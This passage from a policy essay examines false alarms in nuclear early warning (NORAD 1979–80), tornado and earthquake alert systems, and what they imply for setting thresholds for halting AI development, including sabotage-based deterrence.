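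According to a widely repeated figure, the system produced 20,784 false indications of attack between 1977 and 1984, and more than 5% of them needed a second look. The Senate count covers only 18 months of that period, which is enough to check whether the total is plausible but not to confirm it. The published figure averages about 2,600 a year, close to the rate of about 2,500 routine conferences a year in the Senate count. Conferences about possible threats came to 5% of the routine number in 1979 and 3% in the first half of 1980, so "more than 5%" looks slightly high for those months.

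"False indications of attack" is a misleading description, though, because according to Hart and Goldwater, all 3,703 routine conferences followed either a real physical event or a change to the sensors, and none concerned a threatening or ambiguous launch. Very few of the people involved can have thought a war was starting. The four threat assessment conferences in 18 months are a more useful count. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported a roughly similar rate in October 1979, when he wrote that such calls reached the White House two or three times a year. There had been more in 1978, when Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, recorded the third of the year by 21 June.

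### Test data on a live screen

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a mass missile attack. Accounts of its size differ. Brown's report to Carter, which Odom forwarded with a covering note (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*), mentions more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, while a National Security Archive headline gives 1,400 ballistic missiles in all. NORAD had been testing software on its operational computers, and a test scenario had got into the live system. Its commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce how the data had crossed over. Newspapers wrongly reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape.

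The display was realistic enough that NORAD's staff could not at first tell it from an attack, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. But within 60 seconds officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no submarine missiles, though both systems were working normally. Brown says officials conclusively judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time NORAD took to become confident that no attack was under way. In a real attack, either delay would have used up most of the time left after radar confirmation.

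Ten fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, the command post without the president. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile and bomber crews were alerted. Brown wrote within days of the alarm and had access to the commanders, but he was also defending the system to Carter, and he advised him to stress publicly that the forces had never been activated.

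Sources disagree on the date of the best-known story about these alarms. In Gates's version, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to report that the other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski hadn't woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The time of the first call fits June better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

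NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got one, for $16 million.

### A 46-cent chip

On 3 June 1980 SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC rang NORAD, whose own screens showed no launches. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered the alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. SAC's screens then showed intercontinental missiles, and some time later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles.

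Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the posts were seeing different attacks, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew that there was no threat. Calling it triggered the protective steps for that stage, a procedure designed to start quickly but with no equally quick way to stop. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong, and stayed in the air for several hours.

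The cause was a failed 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. False warnings appeared again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

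GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists another threat assessment conference on 6 June. The Senate report doesn't, and the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says officers contained the alarm at a lower stage. The memo is probably right, since its author was following events as they happened.

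NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to everyone else. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Under the new rules, in most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors. The check improved accuracy and added almost no delay because that feed was already in the room.

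### When the sensors did detect something

In the November and June alarms, working sensors contradicted a faulty computer. Two other alarms were harder to judge because radar had detected something real.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a conference call. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat "high confidence" and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The rules required the duty officer to move to a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but he held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was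 passing.

The duty officer reached the right conclusion by departing from the procedure. Following it would probably have changed little. Odom pointed out that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but with only uncertain data to offer. Faster communication would have put the same ambiguous warning in front of more senior people.

In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired real missiles in a training exercise, and the possible flight path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called a threat assessment conference, which ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's command aircraft had begun to roll. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) thought the officers might have been able to avoid the conference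 but were prudent to call it.

In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated a handful of American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, though he was not sure there was one. In 1995 a research rocket launched from Norway set off a Russian alert, and President Yeltsin opened the briefcase he could have used to order a response.

### Whether operators stopped believing the warnings

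If false alarms caused compliance decay here, it should have appeared among the bomber crews or the officers reading the screens. The crews showed no sign of it, starting their engines on 3 June and again on 6 June. But soldiers under orders have little choice, and starting an engine takes little effort, so this is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a second needless halt.

Officers became harder to convince that a warning was real. NORAD launched fighters during the false alarm of November 1979 but not during the one in June 1980. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of launch on warning, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. These changes could mean that operators had learned to recognise errors, or that they had begun to assume warnings were errors. Either would reduce the number of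 false alerts, and only the response to a real attack would have shown which had happened.

Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers but described an air of confusion after the controllers had dismissed the data, and asked whether they could have coped with a real attack that arrived just after a stray signal. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data caused by its own equipment, though its spokesmen thought such data appeared two or three times a year.

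### The argument over alert

Blair argued that adding launch under attack to the war plan had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. He had practised launching on warning about a hundred times as a young officer in the early 1970s, and he feared that a well-drilled system could one day respond to a false alarm with a real launch. Odom criticised the option from inside the White House. He wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to show that US missiles were under attack, that the retaliatory strike would hit empty Soviet silos, and that its explosions could destroy American missiles sent later.

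The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* (2021) rejects the description of US land-based missiles as being on hair-trigger alert. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said that hair-trigger alert is "not a thing". He argued that, by the same logic, every car parked in a driveway is on a hair trigger. The missiles can launch within minutes of a president's order, but the president can instead wait for warheads to land and still retaliate. Launch crews must also decode and authenticate the order before they can unlock a missile.

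The decoding and unlocking protect against an unauthorised launch. They don't help if the president gives a valid order because of a false warning, which is what worried Blair. Heritage answers that a real attack would probably come during a crisis, so an alarm in quiet times is easy to doubt. This reasoning about base rates is sound, but it also means that a false alarm during a crisis would be much easier to believe. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, said launch on warning was "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 mostly tested the system in calmer conditions than those he had in mind.

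Ford, a former US arms control official, thinks the two sides are arguing about different things. The critics are right that the United States has a launch-on-warning capability, and the defenders are right that it has no policy of using it. The remaining disagreement is about how sure a president would want to be with eight minutes left, which nobody can observe in advance.

Critics often propose "de-alerting", which means altering the missiles so that a launch takes hours, days or months to prepare. Ford argues that this reduces the risk of an accidental launch but may increase the risk of a deliberate attack by making deterrence look weak. He thinks this trade-off has produced a stalemate. He would rather keep the missiles ready and remove the reasons to launch quickly. If missile defences and a tougher command network could survive a first strike, a president could ride out an attack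 and respond afterwards, and so would not have to decide on the basis of an uncertain warning. He thinks this would not significantly weaken deterrence. But Russia has long objected to American missile defences, so the proposal may be harder to separate from the arms race than he suggests.

Winnefeld would give the president a third choice besides launching at once and doing nothing. Under "decide under attack", the president orders a response by submarines, bombers that have already taken off and whatever land-based missiles survive. The order takes effect a few hours later. If the warning was false, the command system is still intact and the president cancels the order. If the attack was real and has killed the president, the forces carry out the order. A president who was certain could still launch immediately.

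Under this scheme, the weapons fire if nobody sends another message, whereas the AI chips described earlier stop if they don't receive a permission signal every minute. A mistaken launch would require a false warning, a presidential order, and then either the loss of the whole command network in peacetime or the loss of the president with no successor at hand. Winnefeld considers that combination extremely remote. Having watched many exercises, he thinks it much more likely that a president will be unsure during the few minutes that matter and choose wrongly. He relies on professional judgement and gives no figures, but a delay of hours would have been long enough to clear every American alarm described here, most of which took less than ten minutes to resolve.

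### What a close call proves

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile because of a false warning. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, calls the problem of interpreting this record the "catch 22 of close calls". Each alarm that ended safely can be evidence that the safeguards work or that we have only been lucky so far.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous these alarms were. Brown found "considerable reassurance" in the November alarm. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. GAO testified in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a reaction. No official came close to ordering a launch, but aircraft did take off needlessly.

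The number of successes is too small to show that the risk of a mistaken launch was low. If each threat assessment conference carried the same chance of ending in a mistaken launch, four conferences without one would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 53%. Including all 147 possible threats that officers assessed in those 18 months lowers the limit to 2%, but at nearly 100 assessments a year, even 2% would mean about two mistaken launches annually. The true risk was surely far lower, but the evidence for that is how the officers cleared the alarms.

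The margin of safety varied between alarms. In November 1979 two kinds of working sensor contradicted the display, so a disaster would have needed further failures or a very unlucky coincidence. Sagan suggests that a Soviet missile test at the same moment would have given the satellites something to detect. Such tests were routine, and an exercise caused the alarm of March 1980. The margin was thinner in October 1979, when it consisted of one missing radar track and an officer's decision to wait. Sagan also criticises blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, because officials can replace the part and persuade themselves that the system is foolproof. After the November alarm, NORAD's commander reported stringent safeguards against a repetition, but the next false attack appeared within months from a different cause.

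### From launching missiles to halting AI

In the one-shot rule for a launch on warning, *F*, the harm from a false alarm, is a nuclear war started by mistake. *M*, the loss averted, is smaller than it first appears, because firing back doesn't stop any incoming warheads and submarines at sea can retaliate whether or not the silos survive. Launching immediately preserves only the ability to use the land-based missiles and whatever deterrence depends on that ability. If *F* is 100 times *M*, the president should be 99% sure before launching.

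For most AI halts, a false alarm is probably less harmful than a missed emergency, whereas the reverse is true of launch on warning. A developer can usually restart a training run or restore public access after a mistaken halt, but the harm from a missed emergency may be irreversible, so even a small probability of danger can justify a halt. Somebody can therefore consistently think launch on warning is reckless and favour hair-trigger halts, because both positions come from weighing the same two harms.

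The reversal has limits. The effects of a halt can be hard to undo if hospitals or power companies depend on the model, or if a rival uses the pause to get ahead. Some AI emergencies will allow second chances, as most industrial accidents do. A fixed halt policy also deters less than a nuclear threat, because a malfunctioning model may not respond to threats.

A hair-trigger halt is closer to the bomber crews starting their engines. SAC's controller could order that on weak evidence without asking the president, and could reverse it within minutes. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice because the aircraft had very little time to escape an attack and starting their engines didn't commit anyone to war. In the graded response described earlier, an engineer on duty could likewise cut a model's internet access and leave the full halt to senior people. Written procedures would need to set out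 beforehand what the engineer may do at each stage, including how to stand down. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off after the all-clear because nobody had dealt with standing down.

Reversible steps can still frighten other people. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter after the November alarm that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with one of their own, a US defence official would not rule it out. An AI halt is unlikely to provoke a military response, but a sudden stop at one company could lead a rival government to suspect a breakthrough or a serious accident. It would help if officials planning a halt decided whom they will tell.

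The warning system's best feature was its independent second check. SAC could see the sensors' data without relying on NORAD's computers. The AI equivalent of NORAD's display would be a single dashboard that combines all of a developer's safety tests. An official who can see only the dashboard can't tell a software fault there from a dangerous model. Access to the raw logs from separate machines would let the official check quickly. But AI tests may share blind spots, and they don't differ from one another as clearly as heat detection differs from radar.

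### Deterrence by sabotage

The nuclear comparison fits best where the response to a warning is itself an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that seemed close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the major powers already deter each other in this way. To make this deterrence more stable, they propose that states spell out the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and make their AI projects easier to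 inspect.

Sabotage is an unusual kind of halt because the state that carries it out loses little directly from the stoppage, while its rival loses the training run. The attacker does risk retaliation, which could be very severe after an air strike on a nuclear-armed country. In that case, *F* is close to what it is for a mistaken missile launch. *M* may also be enormous if the attacker believes that the alternative is permanent domination by a rival. With both values so high and so uncertain, the rule gives little guidance on where to put the threshold.

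Evidence of AI progress is also worse than NORAD's evidence of a missile launch. A launch produces heat that a satellite can detect, and within half an hour everyone knows whether the warning was true. AI progress may come from a better algorithm that leaves no trace outside a laboratory. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot watch each other's progress reliably enough for deterrence to work. They could miss a real advance, or misread an ordinary project and attack it. A state sabotaged by mistake could show its records to prove that it had been far from the threshold for attack, but its rival would have little reason to believe them.

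In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that if the trigger for an attack is the point at which AI begins to improve itself rapidly, rivals may not notice in time to act. He would set the trigger earlier, at developments that outsiders can see. Rivals would then be less likely to miss a dangerous project, but they would also threaten projects that are still far from dangerous, so more of their attacks would be responses to false alarms.

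Supporters of MAIM can reply that deterrence has always tolerated some ambiguity, and that an AI project takes months while a missile arrives in half an hour. The longer timeline would usually leave time to consult a second source of intelligence or ask the other government directly. Covert sabotage is also a smaller first step than an air strike, but it creates a new kind of ambiguous warning for the other side. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may mistake a software bug for an attack.

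Time pressure could also return. Leaders are tempted to launch land-based missiles early because the missiles may not survive an attack, and an attacker could feel similar pressure to act early if a rival were about to move its computers underground or spread them over many sites. Ford's remedy for nuclear forces was to make waiting safer. Here, that would mean giving each side enough access to the other's projects that it could safely wait for confirmation. Rivals are likely to resist this as long as they fear that inspectors will steal the technology or use what they learn to plan the sabotage.

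## Tornado and earthquake warnings: whether false alarms reduce compliance

People can choose whether to act on a tornado warning, so their behaviour is better evidence of whether false alarms reduce compliance than that of the bomber crews who started their engines under orders in June 1980. They also get many false alarms, since about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false. Researchers have looked for a "cry wolf" effect in laboratories, casualty records and surveys, and they disagree about how large it is and whether it exists.

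### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described some of the earliest experiments on false alarms in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again while recording signs of fear such as heart rate. The second threat frightened them less. But people can walk to a shelter without being afraid, so less fear doesn't necessarily mean less compliance.

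In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and a computer's advice, then chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. Some participants got more false alarms than others. According to the press release, which InsuranceNewsNet reprinted as *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants and found a statistically significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size.

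Other researchers cite the same experiment as evidence against the effect, because lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both results can be true if people notice only a large change in how often the advice is wrong. Participants also trusted and followed warnings more when they included a probability. This makes sense, since a warm night doesn't contradict a forecast of a 40% chance of ice. A halt order could likewise state how likely officials think the danger is.

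Evidence from driving simulators is mixed too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some experiments in which false alarms made drivers less responsive to collision warnings and others in which they made little difference. In its own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable.

### Tornado deaths and warning time

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for the effect in casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that turn out to be false (not the false-alarm rate used earlier). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal.

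That is a large effect, but the evidence is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored warnings. Some kinds of storm may be both harder to forecast and harder to survive, and statistical controls may not fully separate this from a cry-wolf effect.

They also found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by raising or lowering its warning threshold. A lower threshold would catch more tornadoes, but the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit.

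As the weather service concentrated on cutting false alarms, the average lead time for tornado warnings fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. James Spann, an Alabama television forecaster, said he didn't mind losing a little lead time if it meant fewer false alarms. If Simmons and Sutter are right, giving up lead time to reduce false alarms should have made little difference to casualties.

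### Two surveys with opposite answers

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues compared what people said they had done during a recent warning with the false-alarm ratio in each county. They completed 804 telephone interviews, each within a month of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto made a similar comparison using four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016.

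The table shows how the odds of taking protective action changed when a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. The odds are the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting. The 95% ranges are approximate, calculated from the published coefficients and significance levels.

| Survey | Change in odds of acting | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −28% to −7% |
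| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The range for Trainor and colleagues doesn't overlap with either of the others, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Their result for sheltering was even stronger. A false-alarm ratio ten points higher cut the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

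These results bear on the ten-year example given earlier, in which the best threshold for a halt depended on how much each false alarm reduced compliance. If one more of a county's ten warnings had been false, its false-alarm ratio would be ten points higher. If 80% of residents would otherwise have acted, the estimate from Trainor and colleagues implies that about 77% would act at the higher ratio, a relative loss of roughly 4%. In the ten-year example, a 4% loss of compliance per false alarm favours the middle threshold.

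Lim and colleagues also looked at the number of warnings in each county, almost nine in ten of which were false. Each extra warning was associated with about 1% higher odds of acting, which is not distinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error, each extra warning could have lowered the odds by at most about 0.8%. The share of people who act would fall by even less, and so small a fall would favour the lowest threshold. The two best surveys of real behaviour therefore support different triggers, if their results apply to halts at all.

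Neither survey is strong enough to outweigh the other. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their own result. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, all by landline, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% in the counties surveyed. Lim and colleagues had a larger sample, but they recruited it through a commercial online panel and relied on people's memories of a past tornado, which may have faded.

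### What people count as a false alarm

Most people don't know how often their local warnings are wrong. In a survey by Lim and colleagues, respondents guessed that 39% were false, when the true average in their counties was about 87%. Their guesses were essentially uncorrelated with the true figures. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how often warnings were false, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), and 65% chose 1 or 2, although most of the counties had false-alarm ratios above 50%.

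This would explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect, but it makes the result from Trainor and colleagues more puzzling, because it is unclear how a ratio that people don't know could change what they do. People may react to individual false alarms without keeping count. High-ratio counties may also differ in some other way, such as having weaker tornadoes, that makes people less inclined to shelter.

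In both surveys, people who believed false alarms were common were no less likely to act. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, they were slightly more likely to act, possibly because cautious people pay attention to every warning and so notice more of the false ones.

Part of the gap between guesses and true figures comes from differing definitions of a false alarm. The weather service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. A resident may not consider it false if a funnel cloud passes overhead or a tornado strikes the next town. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

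How much compliance falls after false alarms would then depend partly on whether people think officials had a good reason to act. But Trainor and colleagues found no reliable link between how a person defines a false alarm and whether they took protective action. Whether officials had a good reason clearly affects how people assign blame, but it may have much less effect on how they respond to a siren.

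Lim and colleagues also asked people how they expected to react after a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow it, while 38% said they would second-guess it. On average, they expected to feel much more relief and gratitude than during the warning itself, and no more anger. The question was hypothetical, and respondents probably described themselves too favorably. Still, relief is a plausible reaction to leaving shelter and finding the house undamaged.

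### Earthquakes and the price of a few seconds

Earthquake warning systems give people only seconds of notice, compared with minutes for tornado warnings. They detect earthquakes that have already started rather than predicting them. Sensors near the starting point pick up the first, faster waves, and computers estimate the earthquake's size and location. Phones farther away then receive an alert before the stronger, slower waves arrive.

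Strong shaking travels at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so it reaches a town 50 kilometres away in about 14 seconds. If detection and the first estimate take five seconds and delivery takes two, residents get seven seconds to crawl under a table. Waiting four more seconds for data would improve the estimate but cut the warning to three seconds.

Waiting helps because a large earthquake can begin much like a small one and keep growing as the fault tears. In *The limits of earthquake early warning* (2018), Sarah Minson of the US Geological Survey (USGS) and colleagues found that people who want an alert only when the system predicts strong shaking often get it too late, because the shaking has nearly reached them by the time the prediction is that high. Accepting alerts for weak shaking gives people more time, but it also means many alerts for earthquakes that do no damage.

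In a 2019 follow-up, Minson and colleagues showed that a perfect estimate of the earthquake's size would not solve the problem, because the shaking varies so much from place to place. Users who can tolerate false alarms do best with an alert threshold far below the level of shaking that causes damage. A low threshold suits precautions that cause little disruption, such as a child getting under a desk for a minute. A factory that stops its production line may lose a day's output, so it should wait for stronger evidence. The one-shot rule applies here, with a different *F* for each action.

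The same earthquake can therefore justify one action but not another, and so can the same AI warning. A developer that regularly saves its progress can stop a training run for an afternoon and lose little more than that time. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use would be much more expensive, so it should have a higher threshold unless the harm it could prevent is proportionally greater.

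How long a warning system should wait for more data also depends on how close the danger is. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, triggered phone alerts in northern Nevada, more than 180 miles away. *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026) reports that the first estimate was too high, which extended the warning area as far as Reno. Shaking would have taken about 80 seconds to reach the city. Ten more seconds of data might have spared Reno the alert, and would still have left more than a minute's warning if the danger had been real, but people near Willits could not have waited that long. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Palma that she would rather receive an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

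Delivery delays can also reduce warning time, regardless of an alert's accuracy. Saunders and Wald (2025), in *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, compared when the West Coast's ShakeAlert system issued alerts with what people reported. Many had less warning than expected, or got the alert late or not at all, which suggests that delivery delays were long and uneven.

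### The Nevada earthquake that never happened

On the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts telling them to drop and hold on to something sturdy. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that this was the system's first mistaken warning since it began sending alerts in October 2019.

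USGS explained in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) that five seismometers had appeared to detect the earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. Because three of the readings shared one cause, the five together were weaker confirmation than they appeared. The software's safeguards against such bad signals failed.

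USGS cancelled the alert quickly, and technicians temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations. Disconnecting them made another false alarm less likely, but presumably also slowed detection of a real earthquake in Nevada. In January the agency said it was changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping the requirement for "extremely rapid" detection. It did not announce a longer wait before alerts.

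The political reaction took longer to settle than the technical one. In a letter, five members of Congress from California demanded an explanation and asked which criteria determine whether an alert goes out (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom linked the error to federal budget cuts, and the Interior Department called that deeply irresponsible. Nobody in the dispute seems to have suggested switching the system off.

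SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that the USGS's automatic detection system listed several more false earthquakes in March 2026, though this time no phone alarms sounded. In April a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck Lyon County, the supposed site of the earlier false one, and ShakeAlert sent a notification. This was a good opportunity to see whether people still responded, but ECNS's *5.7 magnitude earthquake hits U.S. state Nevada* (2026), which reports no significant damage or injuries, doesn't mention whether anyone took cover. By September, officials were planning a statewide network despite the false alarm, according to 2 News Nevada's *Nevada plan aims to bring earthquake early warnings to the state*.

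### How much one bad alert costs

Israel's first public earthquake alert, on 26 October 2024, was also false. The system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people in part of the country. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) surveyed 1,043 people and compared those who received the alert with those who did not. Respondents remained largely willing to follow earthquake warnings and tolerated false ones fairly well. They were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, after a year in which missile alerts were almost daily.

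During the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, an evacuation message meant for a small area went to the whole county, which has more than nine million residents. *From fire to fault* (Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues, 2025) found that the mistake had little effect on trust in phone alerts. People who had received more alerts trusted them more. Those who had to evacuate and got an alert late or never were the unhappiest, which supports Paté-Cornell's point that missed warnings damage trust too.

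For volcanoes, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, which was later seen as justified although no major eruption followed, with the lasting criticism after officials failed to warn of deadly eruptions elsewhere. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, so that a quiet week doesn't look like a failed prediction.

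These surveys measured attitudes after one conspicuous error, and repeated errors may have a different effect. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State downstream of a dam, the dam's evacuation alarm has gone off by mistake several times. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident says she no longer trusts the alarm and would now wait to find out whether it was real. The mayor has driven to the evacuation site each time and waited for the townspeople, but "nobody's coming up". Carnation is only one town, but obeying its alarm means leaving home, which is much more trouble than getting under a table, and its residents have no memory of a real emergency to set against the false ones.

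### Whether an explanation helps

On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The agency had no cancellation message ready and took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. It later required two people to approve an alert and prepared a cancellation message.

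Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with those from the 38 minutes after. Before the correction, people were mostly passing on the missile alert and trying to find out whether it was true. Afterwards, they were relieved that there was no missile, but many denounced the authorities and said they didn't trust them.

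The tweets can't show whether the fuller explanation, which came out over the following weeks, restored any trust. Everybody in Hawaii could read it, so there was no comparison group that got the alarm without the explanation. West Coast residents surveyed about ShakeAlert were widely tolerant of errors, but they did want to hear quickly what had gone wrong. An explanation might also persuade people that a warning was reasonable, but the tornado survey suggests that this may affect blame more than behaviour.

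A false halt of an AI model would be harder to explain than Hawaii's false missile alert. In Hawaii everyone could see within the hour that no missile had landed, whereas a company and a government may never agree that a halt was a false alarm. An official could still explain the evidence and why it seemed sufficient at the time, if security rules allowed it.

### Obeying an unwelcome order

People sometimes obey an order they think is mistaken. The psychologist Tom Tyler examined why in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents. People who thought the police and courts had a right to be obeyed reported breaking fewer laws, and this belief mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be caught. The belief depended heavily on whether the authorities had treated them fairly. They wanted a chance to give their side of the story, a neutral decision-maker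 and respectful treatment, even when the decision went against them.

Tyler's respondents reported their own behaviour on everyday matters such as speeding and littering, where obeying the law requires little sacrifice. It is also hard to prove that fair treatment caused the obedience, since law-abiding people may view the police more favourably. But if he is right, an authority can protect compliance by treating people fairly when it makes mistakes, even if it becomes no more accurate.

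A hair-trigger halt leaves no time for a hearing before the order takes effect. The hearing would have to come soon afterwards, ideally led by someone other than the official who gave the order. This would not delay the halt, and it would provide the confirmation that the official skipped. Using the same threshold for every company would also help, because a halt that stopped one developer while its rival carried on with a similar model would look unfair even if it was accurate.

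Fair treatment may not be enough to secure obedience if people think the activity was right. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* reports experiments in which people who agreed with a punished act saw the authority that punished it as less legitimate and were less willing to obey it. In one experiment, 414 participants were asked whether they would respect new park closing hours set by the police department that had punished the act. Many AI developers believe their work will save lives, so they may object to a halt more strongly than a motorist objects to a speeding ticket.

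### Households and AI companies

People who shelter from a tornado protect themselves and their families, so they have a reason to obey a warning even if they dislike the forecaster. A company that halts a model bears much of the cost itself, mainly to protect other people, and may have a reason to refuse even when it believes the warning. The relief that Lim and colleagues describe among families is therefore a poor guide to how a board of directors would react after a halt that lost the company a month of revenue.

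People may also keep responding to tornado warnings because they don't know that seven in eight local warnings are false. Each AI company would know exactly how many halts there had been and how much each had cost. Compliance could therefore decline faster among AI companies than among the public, even if Lim and colleagues are right about tornadoes.

Unlike a tornado warning, which is advice, a halt is an order that a government can enforce by fining a company or cutting off its access to computing power. A false alarm may therefore not lead to open defiance. The company might sue, lobby to weaken the law, or report the next worrying test result more slowly, all while still complying. Slower reporting would be especially harmful because it would delay detection, and a survey that measured only compliance would miss it.

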